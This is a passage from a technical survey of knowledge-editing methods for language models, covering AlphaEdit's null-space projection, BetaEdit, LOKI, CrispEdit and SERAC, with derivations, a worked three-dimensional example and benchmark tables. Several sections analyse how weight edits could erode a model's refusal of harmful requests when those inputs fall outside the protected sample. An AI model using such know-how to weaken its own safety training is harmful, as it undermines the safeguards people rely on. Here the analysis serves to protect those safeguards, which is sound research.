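This eigenvalue is the sum of the squared components of all preserved keys $k_j$ along $u_i$. It is large when the sampled keys have large components along $u_i$ overall, and zero when none of them has any component in that direction.

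Fang and colleagues keep the eigenvectors with eigenvalues below 0.01 and discard the rest. With the kept eigenvectors as the columns of a matrix $U_0$, the projector is

$$P=U_0U_0^{\top}$$

Multiplying a key by $P$ removes its components along the discarded directions and leaves the others unchanged. Projecting a second time has no further effect, so $P^2=P$. The preserved keys have almost no component along the kept directions, so $PK_0\approx 0$, and any weight change of the form $\tilde\Delta P$ leaves the preserved outputs almost unchanged.

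The cutoff of 0.01 absorbs rounding errors and also makes edits possible. Liu and colleagues point out that $K_0K_0^{\top}$ typically has no eigenvalue that is exactly zero, so requiring eigenvalues of exactly zero would leave no direction in which to write anything. The cutoff counts rarely used directions as unused, which causes some leakage.

The projector depends on the model, the layer and the sample, but not on the facts to be edited, so an editor can compute it once for each layer and reuse it for every later edit. For LLaMA3 8B, Fang and colleagues supply the key statistics for download with their code.

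### Solving for the update

AlphaEdit finds the keys $K_1$ and target values $V_1$ of the new facts in the same way as MEMIT. The difference is in how it computes the weight change. It writes the change as $\tilde\Delta P$, where $\tilde\Delta$ can be any matrix of the right size, and minimizes

$$\|(W+\tilde\Delta P)K_1-V_1\|^2+\|\tilde\Delta PK_p\|^2+\lambda_n\|\tilde\Delta P\|^2$$

The first term is the error on the new facts. The second penalizes changes to what the model retrieves for facts edited in earlier rounds, whose keys are in $K_p$. The last penalizes the size of the change, with weight $\lambda_n$. MEMIT's preservation term, the error on $K_0$, is not needed because the projection already preserves the outputs for those keys.

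The term for earlier edits is necessary because the projector is computed from a sample of the original model's keys, so it doesn't protect facts added by editing. The new values for those facts lie in the same directions that later edits will use. The term is an ordinary penalty, so a later edit can still disturb earlier ones.

To find the minimum, set the derivative with respect to $\tilde\Delta$ to zero. With $R=V_1-WK_1$ for the gap between the target values and the current ones, this gives

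$$(\tilde\Delta PK_1-R)K_1^{\top}P+\tilde\Delta PK_pK_p^{\top}P+\lambda_n\tilde\Delta P=0$$

Here the last term uses $P^2=P$. Moving $R$ to the other side and collecting the factors of $\tilde\Delta P$ produces the exact solution:

$$\Delta=\tilde\Delta P=RK_1^{\top}P\,\big(K_pK_p^{\top}P+K_1K_1^{\top}P+\lambda_nI\big)^{-1}$$

The size term $\lambda_nI$ also makes the matrix in parentheses invertible, which it would not be otherwise because $P$ maps many directions to zero. The formula uses $K_p$ only through the product $K_pK_p^{\top}$, whose dimensions do not grow as edits accumulate. An editor can therefore add the corresponding product for each round's keys to a running total and then discard the keys.

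MEMIT's solution, for comparison, is

$$\Delta=RK_1^{\top}\,(C_0+K_1K_1^{\top})^{-1}$$

Both formulas use the same information about the preserved text, since $C_0$ is $K_0K_0^{\top}$ up to scaling. MEMIT penalizes weight changes along a direction more heavily the more the preserved text uses that direction, but it will still change the weights along any direction if this improves the fit to the new facts enough. In AlphaEdit, $C_0$ disappears from the inverse and affects the result only through $P$, which blocks all changes along directions above the cutoff. Changes along the remaining directions are penalized only by the size term and the term for earlier edits.

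An edit that covers several layers needs a separate projector for each layer. Meng and colleagues spread the edit across layers by having each one close a share of the remaining gap between the model's internal state and the target state. In GPT-J, where they edit six layers, the lowest layer is meant to close a sixth of the gap, the next a fifth of what is left, and so on up to the top layer, which is meant to close whatever remains. They recompute the internal state after each layer's update, so higher layers can partly make up for a shortfall in a lower one.

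### A worked example in three dimensions

Suppose the memory takes keys with three entries and returns a single number. The weights are $W=(2,1,0)$, and the preserved keys $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$ currently retrieve 2 and 1. The new fact's key, $k=(0.6,0,0.8)$, should retrieve 3.2 but currently retrieves $2\times0.6=1.2$, so the gap $R$ is 2.

The simplest update that closes the gap is $Rk^{\top}/(k^{\top}k)$, which points along the new key and does not depend on the preserved keys. Since $k$ has length 1, the update is $(1.2,0,1.6)$. The output for the new key is then 3.2, as intended, but the output for the first preserved key also rises from 2 to 3.2.

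For AlphaEdit, the two preserved keys give

$$K_0K_0^{\top}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad P=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\0&0&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Only the third direction has an eigenvalue below 0.01, so an update must have the form $(0,0,d)$. The new key has a component of 0.8 in that direction. Closing the whole gap requires $0.8d=2$, so $d=2.5$.

The size term changes this result considerably. With no earlier edits and $\lambda_n=1$, AlphaEdit minimizes $(0.8d-2)^2+d^2$, which gives $d=1.6/1.64\approx0.98$. The preserved outputs still do not change, but the new key retrieves only about 1.98.

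The table lists these updates and the result of projecting the simple update after computing it. The last column shows the effect on $(0,0.6,0.8)$, a key outside the preserved sample.

| Update | Weight change | Shift for (1,0,0) | Output for the new key (target 3.2) | Shift for (0,0.6,0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rank-one | (1.2, 0, 1.6) | 1.2 | 3.2 | 1.28 |
| Plain rank-one, then projected | (0, 0, 1.6) | 0 | 2.48 | 1.28 |
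| Solved within the null space | (0, 0, 2.5) | 0 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| The same with the size term | (0, 0, 0.98) | 0 | 1.98 | 0.78 |

Projecting a finished update protects the preserved keys but removes part of the edit. Solving for the update within the null space recovers that part by making a larger change in the one direction still allowed. As the last column shows, this moves the unsampled key by 2.0, more than an unprotected edit would. Projection shifts the disturbance away from the sampled keys and can increase it for keys that share the allowed directions.

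For a single edit with no earlier ones, the size term lets the update close a fraction $\|Pk\|^2/(\|Pk\|^2+\lambda_n)$ of the gap. In the example, this fraction is $0.64/1.64$, or 39 percent. If the projected key were ten units long, the fraction would be 99 percent. An edit's success therefore depends on how much of its key remains after the projection. A new fact with the key $(0.6,0.8,0)$ could not be written, because $Pk=0$ and no permitted update has any effect on it.

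With these numbers, MEMIT's formula also gives $(0,0,2.5)$. When one direction is completely unused, least squares can reduce both of its errors to zero, so the projection has no advantage. The two methods differ when the preserved text uses a direction slightly. For example, adding a third preserved key, $(0,0,0.05)$, gives the third direction an eigenvalue of 0.0025, still below AlphaEdit's cutoff. Without the size term, the projected update stays at $(0,0,2.5)$, the edit succeeds in full, and the output for the third preserved key moves by 0.125. If MEMIT weights the preserved keys by 100, its update is about $(0.003,0,1.80)$. The third preserved output then moves by only 0.09, but the new key's output reaches only 2.64. Because AlphaEdit ignores small eigenvalues, it achieves more of the edit than MEMIT, which limits changes in those directions to protect the preserved outputs.

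The example also shows why earlier edits need their own term. Suppose the update $(0,0,2.5)$ is in place, and a second edit should raise the output for $(0,0.6,0.8)$ by 1, from 2.6 to 3.6. Only the third direction is open, and both edited keys have a component of 0.8 in it, so any further update changes both outputs equally. With the term for earlier edits and no size term, the best compromise raises both by 0.5. The second fact gets half of its intended change, and the output for the first drifts from 3.2 to 3.7. Two edits seldom conflict this badly in a real layer, which has many more open directions, though still a finite number.

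### What the proof covers

The proof is the equation $(W+\Delta)K_0=WK_0$, which means that if the null space is exact, the edited layer returns the same output as before for every sampled key. Because the layer's second matrix is linear, the same holds for any weighted sum of sampled keys. In the example, the edit preserves the output for $(3,-2,0)$, which was not sampled, just as it does for $(1,0,0)$.

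Fang and colleagues claim more broadly in their abstract that the edited model's output stays unchanged when someone asks about the preserved knowledge. The equation supports this only if the keys at every position in the prompt lie in the span of the sample, because the edited matrix processes every token. In that case the layer's output is unchanged, so every later layer receives the same input as before the edit and the model gives the same answer. If one token of the question has a key outside the span, the layer's output at that position can change, and attention in later layers can carry the change to the answer.

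The accuracy of the span depends on the sample of keys used to estimate it. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026), which proposes a method for merging knowledge edits from several users, notes that a finite number of keys can give only an approximate projector. Suresh and Hariharan add that the editor must also find the right key for the subject, since a projector computed for the wrong token or module protects the wrong directions.

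AlphaEdit's projection protects a disposition such as refusing harmful requests only to the extent that the keys those requests produce lie in the span of keys from Wikipedia triples. Many of their components probably do, because the requests use ordinary words and grammar. But if a direction is active mainly when a user asks for something dangerous, the Wikipedia keys will have little component along it. Its eigenvalue will then be small, and AlphaEdit will treat the direction as available for storing new facts.

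### The original experiments

Fang and colleagues tested AlphaEdit on LLaMA3 8B, GPT-J and GPT2-XL, applying 2,000 sequential edits to each model in 20 rounds of 100. The table gives their CounterFact results, along with specificity scores before editing, which Suresh and Hariharan measured on the same models.

| Model | Efficacy after | Generalization after | Specificity before | Specificity after |
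|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3 8B | 98.9 | 94.2 | 89.5 | 67.9 |
| GPT-J | 99.8 | 96.4 | 83.4 | 75.5 |
| GPT2-XL | 99.5 | 94.0 | 78.1 | 66.4 |

The gain in edit success is large. On LLaMA3, MEMIT, RECT and PRUNE all had an efficacy between 65 and 69 percent after the same 2,000 edits. AlphaEdit's fluency was 622.5, close to the unedited model's 635.2, although Suresh and Hariharan could not reproduce this result. Part of AlphaEdit's lead over MEMIT may come from its term for earlier edits rather than from the projection, since MEMIT performed much better in Liu and colleagues' tests once they gave it such a term.

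Specificity improved less. AlphaEdit scored 67.9 on LLaMA3, compared with 61.4 for RECT, and 75.5 on GPT-J, compared with 72.2 for RECT. The LLaMA3 score still fell by almost 22 points from its original 89.5, losing more than half of its margin over chance.

This drop is consistent with the proof, which covers the keys of CounterFact's neighbors only if they lie in the span of the sample. Because these keys resemble the edited keys, they are likely to share the directions AlphaEdit writes into. In the three-dimensional example, $(0,0.6,0.8)$ is a neighbor of this kind. Because the null space is approximate, there is some leakage even for the sampled keys.

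On ZsRE, AlphaEdit reached 94.5 percent efficacy on LLaMA3, compared with 86.1 percent for RECT. Specificity stayed at about 32 percent, its level before the edits. This is only weak evidence that the edits preserved other knowledge, since ZsRE can miss damage close to the edit.

Fang and colleagues also added the projection to other editors that first locate the relevant layers and then change their weights. They report that it improved most of these editors by an average of 36.4 percent.

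To check for broader damage, they ran six general language tasks on edited models after up to 3,000 edits:

- SST asks whether a sentence expresses a positive or negative sentiment.
- MRPC asks whether two sentences mean the same thing.
- CoLA asks whether a sentence is grammatical.
- RTE and NLI ask whether one sentence follows from another.
- MMLU asks exam questions from many academic subjects.

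AlphaEdit's scores stayed largely unchanged through all 3,000 edits, while those of earlier editors dropped abruptly to near zero. This is strong evidence that the projection prevents the general collapse seen with MEMIT. It also fits the theory, because these tasks consist mostly of ordinary English, and AlphaEdit blocks changes along the directions that ordinary English uses most.

Fang and colleagues go further in the description of their code, saying that the method keeps the distribution of the model's hidden representations invariant. But the overall distribution can look the same before and after editing even if the representations of a small group of inputs, such as harmful requests in a sample of mostly factual prompts, have shifted.

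Fang and colleagues report no test of refusals or fairness, and they mention safety only as a future use of the method. They could have tested refusals on at least one of the models. Their example run for LLaMA3 edits the Instruct version, which Meta trained to follow instructions and to decline dangerous ones. The run pauses after every 500 edits to measure general abilities, and those checks could have included a set of harmful requests.

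## Where the null-space guarantee fails and how later methods repair it

Real models satisfy the conditions of AlphaEdit's proof only approximately, and small errors can build up over thousands of edits. Later methods either restore the penalty that AlphaEdit dropped or change which directions an edit may use.

### Leakage from an approximate null space

Liu and colleagues measure leakage as the overall change in the outputs for the preserved keys:

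$$\|(W+\Delta)K_0-V_0\|_F$$

If the null space were exact, AlphaEdit's leakage would stay at zero after any number of edits. Over 2,000 sequential CounterFact edits on LLaMA3 8B, it was above zero and kept growing, with or without AlphaEdit's term for earlier edits. It was often larger than the leakage of MEMIT, which uses no projection.

The guarantee fails because the eigenvalue cutoff leaves rarely used directions open to edits. If the preserved set in the three-dimensional example also contains the key $(0,0,0.09)$, the third direction has an eigenvalue of $0.09^2=0.0081$, just below the cutoff of 0.01. An edit of size 2.5 in that direction would move the output for this key by $0.09\times2.5=0.225$. Ten edits of the same size and sign would move it by 2.25.

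For a single edit, MEMIT with a weight of 100 on the preserved keys would move this output by only 0.10, but it would achieve less of the edit. AlphaEdit leaks more partly because it achieves more of the edit.

The cutoff also protects rare inputs less than common ones, because an eigenvalue is a sum of squared components over the whole sample. An eigenvalue of 0.0081 could come from 10,000 keys that each have a component of 0.0009, or from a single key with a component of 0.09. The same edit would move the output for the single key 100 times as far as for any of the 10,000.

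It is less clear how much of AlphaEdit's success comes from the projection in the first place. Liu and colleagues compared editing with and without a term for earlier edits on LLaMA3. After 2,000 edits without the term, efficacy was zero and the MMLU score was 10.0. With it, efficacy was 95.6 percent and the MMLU score was 59.8. (They report MMLU as macro-F1, which averages a score over the answer letters. A model that always chose the same one of four letters would get about 10.)

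They also offer an explanation for why protecting earlier edits helps preserve the model's general abilities. The term discourages a new edit from reusing the directions of earlier ones, so the updates overlap less and the total weight change stays smaller. Their proof assumes that the edits do not cancel each other out. When they replaced the earlier edits' keys with random ones in MEMIT, the total weight change still shrank somewhat, but editing performance got worse. *FisherEdit* (2026) examines the same issue with ablations that separate the effects of AlphaEdit's projection and regularization.

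Merging edits from several users can cause further leakage. *FedAlphaEdit* describes a case in which each user's update stays in the null space but the merged update does not. The merging rule multiplies each update by a matrix of weights, which can rotate part of it back into protected directions. On GPT-2 XL with 5,000 edits, about 14 percent of the merged update, measured by norm, lay outside the null space. Edit success fell from 97.1 to 79.7 percent and specificity from 64.4 to 60.2. A plain average of the updates would stay inside the null space, as does the weighted rule that *FedAlphaEdit* proposes.

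### Inputs that the sample does not cover

*On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) argues that AlphaEdit protects only keys that lie mostly within the existing key distribution. If the unsampled key $(0,0.6,0.8)$ in the three-dimensional example belonged to a harmful request, solving for the edit within the null space, without the size term, would raise the shift in that key's output from 1.28 to 2.0.

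A preserved set drawn from Wikipedia could easily miss keys of this kind. AlphaEdit's sample consists of statements about people, places and other subjects, and contains no requests to an assistant, chat formatting or refusals. Edits may therefore still affect any direction that is active mainly for dangerous requests.

This argument does not measure the effect, which may be small for two reasons. First, Wikipedia has articles on bombs and poisons, so the sample may cover much of what distinguishes a harmful request. Second, a single edit with key $k_1$ changes the output for another key $k$ only in proportion to $k_1^{\top}Pk$, the overlap between the two keys after projection. The keys almost always overlap in three dimensions with only one open direction, but in a real layer with thousands of open directions, the key for "Michael Jordan" may barely overlap with the key for a request for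 bomb-making instructions. Small overlaps could still add up over thousands of edits.

Researchers could check this before editing by running a set of harmful requests through the model and recording the keys at the layers to be edited. They would then compute how much of each key survives the projection and how much it overlaps with the keys of the planned edits. Small values would mean that the edits can barely change those layers' outputs for the requests. Large values would show which requests and layers to examine, but would not prove that refusals will fail, since the change might not affect the decision to refuse.

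### Beyond 3,000 edits and beyond the original models

Fang and colleagues stopped at 3,000 edits. Suresh and Hariharan continued to 10,000, with these results on CounterFact:

| Model | Efficacy, 2,000 edits | 5,000 | 10,000 | Specificity, unedited | 2,000 edits | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3 8B | 99.3 | 49.0 | 69.4 | 89.5 | 69.0 | 49.5 | 52.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97.5 | 48.2 | 47.5 | 87.1 | 66.5 | 46.7 | 44.9 |
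| GPT2-XL | 99.5 | 49.2 | 48.5 | 78.1 | 66.1 | 51.3 | 51.8 |
| GPT-J | 99.8 | 48.3 | 97.8 | 83.4 | 75.7 | 51.4 | 62.2 |

At 5,000 edits, all four models scored close to 50 on both measures, as if their preferences were random. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the null space may have filled up. But GPT-J then recovered almost completely, and they leave open whether this was real or an artifact of the evaluation.

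The results suggest a fault at 5,000 edits. The standard errors are consistent with each score covering all the facts edited up to that point, so GPT-J failed on about 2,590 of 5,000 facts at 5,000 edits but only about 220 of 10,000 at 10,000 edits. If both scores are right and come from one continuous run, the model recovered more than 2,300 lost facts while the editor was writing others, which is unlikely for a damaged model.

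Other results support this suspicion. GPT-J's general language scores did not collapse around 5,000 edits. Liu and colleagues measured an efficacy of 95.9 percent for AlphaEdit on GPT-J after 5,000 CounterFact edits and 82.6 percent after 10,000, even though their scoring is stricter. For GPT2-XL, *FedAlphaEdit* reports 97.1 percent after 5,000 edits made by a single party, about twice the reproduction's figure. The batch sizes differ, but that alone seems unlikely to explain the gap.

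The Llama models probably did deteriorate. In the reproduction, LLaMA3 8B's MMLU score fell from about 0.6 to near 0.1 by 10,000 edits, with most of the decline after 5,000 to 7,000. Its score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1. Liu and colleagues found that AlphaEdit's efficacy on the Instruct version was already zero after 5,000 CounterFact edits. These results are good evidence that AlphaEdit's protection is limited, but they do not establish a common breaking point at 5,000 edits.

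AlphaEdit also works better on some newer models than on others. After 2,000 CounterFact edits to Qwen2.5-3B, efficacy was 99.8 percent and specificity had fallen from 84.0 to 80.0, a smaller loss than on any of the original models. But efficacy was 48.9 percent on the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3 and 45.3 percent on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2, and on ZsRE it was below half a percent for both.

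Suresh and Hariharan suspect that Phi-3's fused weight matrices caused its poor results. Phi-3 combines matrices that Llama models store separately, which may make the editor locate the subject in the wrong place and compute the projection for irrelevant directions. But an editing problem cannot explain why, before any edit, Phi-3 gave "Paris" and "Berlin" nearly equal probability when one of them was correct, and had a specificity of only 54.5. Suresh and Hariharan believe the evaluation worked correctly, but a problem with loading or scoring the model seems at least as likely.

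The diagnosis for Gemma-2 is more convincing. One fault was in the scoring. The tokenizer added a start marker to each target answer, which shifted the positions at which the software read the probabilities. After Suresh and Hariharan corrected this, the unedited model strongly preferred "Paris", but the edits still failed. They attribute the remaining failure to a normalization step after the feed-forward part, which rescales its output before the rest of the model uses it. This rescaling can distort the new value an edit inserts, but it should not affect preservation for the sampled keys, because if $\Delta k=0$, the normalization step receives the same input as before the edit.

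In the reproduction, edited models also produced incoherent text even when their efficacy, generalization and specificity scores matched those of Fang and colleagues. Part of the cause was a text-generation function that seemed to misalign prompts of different lengths in a batch. Replacing it brought the unedited models' consistency scores close to the published values, but the edited models' text remained incoherent. Suresh and Hariharan could not determine whether the software or the edits caused the remaining problem.

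*CrispEdit* (Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to suspect that the edits harm a model's other abilities. The researchers had models write their own answers, whereas the usual scores only compare the probabilities of given answers. After 3,000 CounterFact edits with AlphaEdit, LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct's score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, fell from 69.3 to 32.9, and its score on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, fell from 73.5 to 37.5. These losses are much larger than Fang and colleagues' general tests suggested at the same number of edits.

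### BetaEdit and EvoEdit

In BetaEdit, Liu and colleagues keep the projection but restore MEMIT's penalty on changes to the preserved outputs. They collect everything the editor should protect before step $t$ into one matrix:

$$C^{(t)}=\lambda_1K_0K_0^{\top}+\sum_{i<t}K_iK_i^{\top}$$

The first part covers the original knowledge and the second covers all earlier edits. The update is then

$$\Delta_t=R_tK_t^{\top}P_t\big(\lambda_2I+(K_tK_t^{\top}+C^{(t)})P_t\big)^{-1}$$

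AlphaEdit penalizes changes to earlier edits, but its projector protects only the original knowledge. BetaEdit computes its projector $P_t$ from $C^{(t)}$, so it also blocks directions that earlier edits use heavily. Recomputing $P_t$ after every edit would be slow, so Liu and colleagues recompute it every 1,000 edits.

In the example with the key $(0,0,0.09)$, a restored penalty with weight 100 and no size term would lower the update from 2.5 to about 1.10. Leakage would fall from 0.225 to 0.10, as with MEMIT, but the outputs for $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$ would not change. BetaEdit thus makes a weaker edit in directions where the preserved keys have small components, a compromise that AlphaEdit was designed to avoid.

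Liu and colleagues tested this by making 10,000 CounterFact edits one at a time, with a term for earlier edits in all three editors:

| Model | AlphaEdit efficacy | MEMIT efficacy | BetaEdit efficacy | BetaEdit generalization | BetaEdit specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B-Instruct | 0 | 0 | 73.2 | 57.4 | 10.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 0 | 0 | 78.5 | 54.8 | 3.8 |
| GPT-J | 82.6 | 27.2 | 86.0 | 41.8 | 4.1 |

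The specificity scores are low partly because the correct neighbor answer must be the model's top prediction. Even before editing, LLaMA3 scored only 21.8 and Qwen3 14.0. Editing with BetaEdit still reduced LLaMA3's score by more than half and Qwen3's by almost three quarters. General ability held up much better, with LLaMA3 scoring 57.4 on MMLU after all 10,000 edits. On ZsRE, BetaEdit's efficacy on LLaMA3 was 96.6 percent, only a little above MEMIT's 93.2 percent.

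On LLaMA3, BetaEdit needs both of its changes, the restored penalty and the refreshed projector. Removing either one reduced efficacy after 5,000 CounterFact edits from 89.0 percent to zero. On GPT-J, removing either one lowered efficacy by less than a point. MEMIT, which had no projector but did have a term for earlier edits, still reached 87.1 percent on LLaMA3 after 5,000 edits. A fixed projector therefore seems to add little protection at this scale, although differences in penalty strength could also explain the result. When Liu and colleagues added the refreshed projector to MEMIT and two related editors, all three kept working through 10,000 edits.

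BetaEdit's success depends on writing each fact at the subject's name. When Liu and colleagues wrote facts at the last word of the prompt instead, efficacy on LLaMA3 was 54.7 percent after 300 edits and zero after 2,000, even with the term for earlier edits. Many prompts end in the same word, such as "is", so their keys are similar and the edits interfere with each other. Several edits about one person could conflict for the same reason.

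*EvoEdit* (2025) also lets the null space change as edits accumulate. After 10,000 CounterFact edits to LLaMA3 8B, it reports scores of 98.3 for efficacy, 91.2 for generalization and 63.9 for specificity. If it used the usual two-answer scoring, these results are not comparable with BetaEdit's, which were scored more strictly. EvoEdit's scores are well above the reproduction's for AlphaEdit at the same number of edits (69.4, 60.8 and 52.9), but its specificity is still far below the unedited model's 89.5.

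### LOKI

Computing the preserved keys takes time as well as data. Eskandar, Sirera Perelló and colleagues (2026), in *LOKI*, put it at about 56 hours on one A100 processor for LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct. Their editor avoids the step by projecting onto the null space of the weight matrix itself. It requires

$$W\Delta^{\top}=0$$

so that each row of the update is orthogonal to every row of $W$. Such directions always exist because $W$ takes in longer vectors than it puts out. In LLaMA3 8B, keys have 14,336 entries and outputs 4,096, which leaves at least 10,240 directions open. LOKI also chooses new layers for every edit, preferring those whose internal state depends strongly on the model's output and weakly on its input.

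The idea is that the weights already contain information about the model's past inputs, because each training step changes $W$ only along the keys it processes. Eskandar and colleagues use this to prove that any direction unused by all the training keys is in the null space of $W$. But preserving the model's other behavior requires the converse, that every direction in the null space of $W$ is unused by the keys, which does not follow from their proof.

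In the three-dimensional example, the weights are $W=(2,1,0)$. LOKI requires the update to be orthogonal to these weights, and the smallest such update that makes the new key retrieve 3.2 is about $(0.34,-0.67,2.25)$; $2\times0.34-0.67$ is zero up to rounding. This update changes the output for the preserved key $(1,0,0)$ by 0.34 and the output for $(0,1,0)$ by $-0.67$, because LOKI's constraint doesn't make the update orthogonal to the old inputs. AlphaEdit leaves both outputs unchanged.

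In practice, the two null spaces overlap more than they would by chance. At layer 4 of Llama-3, Eskandar and colleagues measured a distance of 2.42 between them, compared with 4.28 for a random subspace of the same size. In their ablation, removing the projection lowered specificity after 1,000 ZsRE edits from 0.88 to 0.49.

In that test, the full method scored 0.91 on efficacy, 0.87 on generalization and 0.88 on specificity, compared with 0.76, 0.88 and 0.65 for AlphaEdit. This is promising, but LOKI's specificity fell from 0.99 after a single edit, and 1,000 edits is too few to show whether LOKI avoids the later collapse.

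### CrispEdit

AlphaEdit tries to keep a layer's output the same for every preserved input, even when a change in that output would not affect the model's answer. Ikram and colleagues constrain the answers more directly. They choose a set of text as a sample of the model's capabilities and pose editing as

$$\min_{\theta}\ L_{\mathrm{edit}}(\theta)\quad\text{such that}\quad d\big(L_{\mathrm{cap}}(\theta),L_{\mathrm{cap}}(\theta_0)\big)\le\varepsilon$$

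$L_{\mathrm{edit}}$ is the error on the new facts, $L_{\mathrm{cap}}$ is the error on the capability text, and $d$ measures how far $L_{\mathrm{cap}}$ has moved. CrispEdit uses a Bregman divergence for $d$, which is the change in loss minus the change predicted by the slope at the original outputs. With the usual next-word loss, this is the KL divergence between the original and the edited predictions. CrispEdit therefore approximates a cap on KL divergence like the one De Cao and colleagues used.

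For small weight changes $\delta$, the divergence is approximately $\tfrac12\delta^{\top}G\delta$, where $G$ is a curvature matrix known as the Gauss-Newton Hessian. A small step in a high-curvature direction changes the predictions a lot, while the weights can move in low-curvature directions with little effect. CrispEdit therefore removes the high-curvature part of the gradient at each step of fine-tuning on the new facts.

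The feed-forward output matrix in LLaMA3 8B has about 59 million weights, so its $G$ would have more than $10^{15}$ entries, far too many to store. Ikram and colleagues therefore approximate $G$ with K-FAC, which replaces it for each layer with a combination of two small matrices. The first records which input directions the capability text uses, much as $K_0K_0^{\top}$ does. The second records how strongly the model's predictions depend on each output direction. K-FAC estimates the curvature of a weight change by multiplying the two, so CrispEdit can write into an input direction that the capability text uses heavily if the predictions depend little on the affected outputs.

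Ikram and colleagues prove that, for a single layer and exact null spaces, CrispEdit allows every update that AlphaEdit allows, because an update that leaves the layer's output unchanged for all the sampled inputs also leaves the predictions unchanged. The larger choice of directions makes it easier to write new facts. However, some of the extra directions are safe only for the capability text, and the model's response to a harmful request might depend on layer outputs that hardly affect its predictions on that text.

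Ikram and colleagues made 3,000 CounterFact edits to LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct and had another language model judge the answers. The first column gives success when the prompt was only the question, and the second gives success when a short instruction to answer came before the question.

| Method | Edit success, bare question | With instruction | MMLU | IFEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 0.3 | 1.2 | 69.5 | 69.3 | 73.5 |
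| AlphaEdit | 50.5 | 74.9 | 47.4 | 32.9 | 37.5 |
| CrispEdit, all edits together | 38.4 | 79.4 | 69.3 | 67.5 | 76.5 |
| CrispEdit, sequential | 39.1 | 66.5 | 67.9 | 68.5 | 73.0 |

CrispEdit preserved general abilities much better, but AlphaEdit was more successful on bare questions. Each general test used only 200 examples, so differences of a few points mean little. The comparison also has no score for CounterFact's neighbors, the facts that editors usually damage most.

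CrispEdit's capability text also came from Wikipedia, which contains few examples of instruction following, yet the edited model still followed instructions on IFEval. Other behavior can apparently survive even when the sample is narrow. Refusals might survive for the same reason, but they depend on a smaller class of inputs, and IFEval does not test them.

### Adding refusals to the protected data

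Most of these editors could protect refusals explicitly, but their experiments used general or factual data:

| Editor | What it protects | How a designer could include refusals |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | Outputs for sampled keys, and earlier edits through a penalty | Add keys from harmful requests to the sample |
| BetaEdit | The same, with earlier edits also in the projector | Add those keys to both the penalty and the projector |
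| LOKI | Whatever the weight matrix responds to | No direct way, because it uses no sample |
| CrispEdit | Predictions on the capability text | Add harmful requests and the model's own replies |

EvoEdit could probably include refusals the way BetaEdit does. LOKI may partly protect refusals without added data, since safety training also changes the weights, but a designer would need a separate constraint to make sure. Ikram and colleagues mention safety only as a future application, in which CrispEdit would remove harmful behavior.

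Adding a few harmful requests to a large sample may not be enough to protect the directions their keys occupy. Suppose 100 of them produce keys with a component of 1 along a direction where 100,000 Wikipedia keys have none. If the software sums the squared components, the eigenvalue is 100 and AlphaEdit blocks edits along that direction. If it averages them over the sample, the eigenvalue is about 0.001, below the cutoff, and AlphaEdit allows those edits. CrispEdit has a similar weakness. In its CounterFact test it blocked the directions that account for 90 percent of the total curvature, and directions that matter only for rare requests could easily fall in the remaining 10 percent.

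A designer could avoid this by analyzing the harmful requests separately and blocking every direction that either sample uses heavily. The same would work for harmless requests that resemble harmful ones and for prompts that test fairness. But each added set leaves fewer directions for new facts, and an edit whose key lies mostly in blocked directions will fail.

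## Editors that leave the model's weights unchanged

Parameter-preserving editors avoid this competition for directions by storing edits separately and using a switch that determines whether an edit applies to each query. Whether the model still refuses as it did before editing then depends mainly on how often the switch is wrong and on what produces the answer when the switch is on.

Let $s(x)$ be 1 if the switch is on for a query $x$ and 0 if it is off. With $f$ for the original model and $h$ for the component that applies the edits, the edited system is

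$$\tilde f(x)=\begin{cases}f(x) & \text{if } s(x)=0\\ h(x,\text{stored edits}) & \text{if } s(x)=1\end{cases}$$

When the switch is off, the same weights process the same input, so every next-word probability is exactly what it was before editing. A model that refused a harmful request with probability 0.95 still refuses it with probability 0.95, whether the store holds one edit or ten thousand. Its treatment of different groups also stays the same, as do tendencies that nobody thought to test.

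This guarantee applies only to a single query, though. If the switch came on for an earlier question in the conversation, the edited answer becomes part of the original model's input and can influence later replies.

### SERAC

SERAC adds three parts to the original model. The edit memory stores each edit as plain text, such as "Who is the UK PM? Boris Johnson". The scope classifier is a small network $g$ that takes one stored edit $z$ and a new query $x$ and estimates the probability that $x$ is in the scope of $z$. The counterfactual model is a second language model, often much smaller than the original, that takes a stored edit followed by the query and generates the answer.

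For each query, SERAC computes $g(z_i,x)$ for every stored edit and picks the edit with the highest value. If that value is at least 0.5, SERAC puts the edit in front of the query and the counterfactual model answers. Otherwise the original model answers. Suppose the memory contains the Boris Johnson edit and the Michael Jordan edit. For the query "Boris Johnson is the PM of where?", the classifier might give the two edits probabilities of 0.91 and 0.02, so the counterfactual model receives the Johnson edit and should answer "the UK". For a question about magnets, both probabilities might be below 0.05, so the original model answers. Using only one edit at a time limits interference between edits, but the counterfactual model receives only one of the edits it needs when a question depends on two.

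Mitchell and colleagues train the classifier and the counterfactual model separately, on a dataset that pairs each edit with examples inside and outside its scope. The classifier minimizes

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log g(z,x_{\mathrm{in}})+\log(1-g(z,x_{\mathrm{out}}))\big]$$

which rewards high probabilities for in-scope queries and low ones for the rest. The counterfactual model minimizes

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(y_{\mathrm{in}}\mid z,x_{\mathrm{in}})\big]$$

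where $y_{\mathrm{in}}$ is the correct answer after the edit. This loss includes only in-scope queries, so the counterfactual model never learns what to do with anything else.

The default classifier encodes the edit and the query as separate vectors and treats the negative squared distance between them as the log-probability that the edit applies to the query. A probability of 0.5 corresponds to a distance of $\sqrt{\ln 2}\approx0.83$, so each stored edit covers a ball of that radius. A slower version processes the edit and the query together and does better when small details matter, such as the difference between a claim about 105,000 deaths and one about 111,000.

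Mitchell and colleagues designed their tests to include queries near the edge of an edit's scope:

- QA uses ZsRE questions, with paraphrases inside the scope and random questions outside it.
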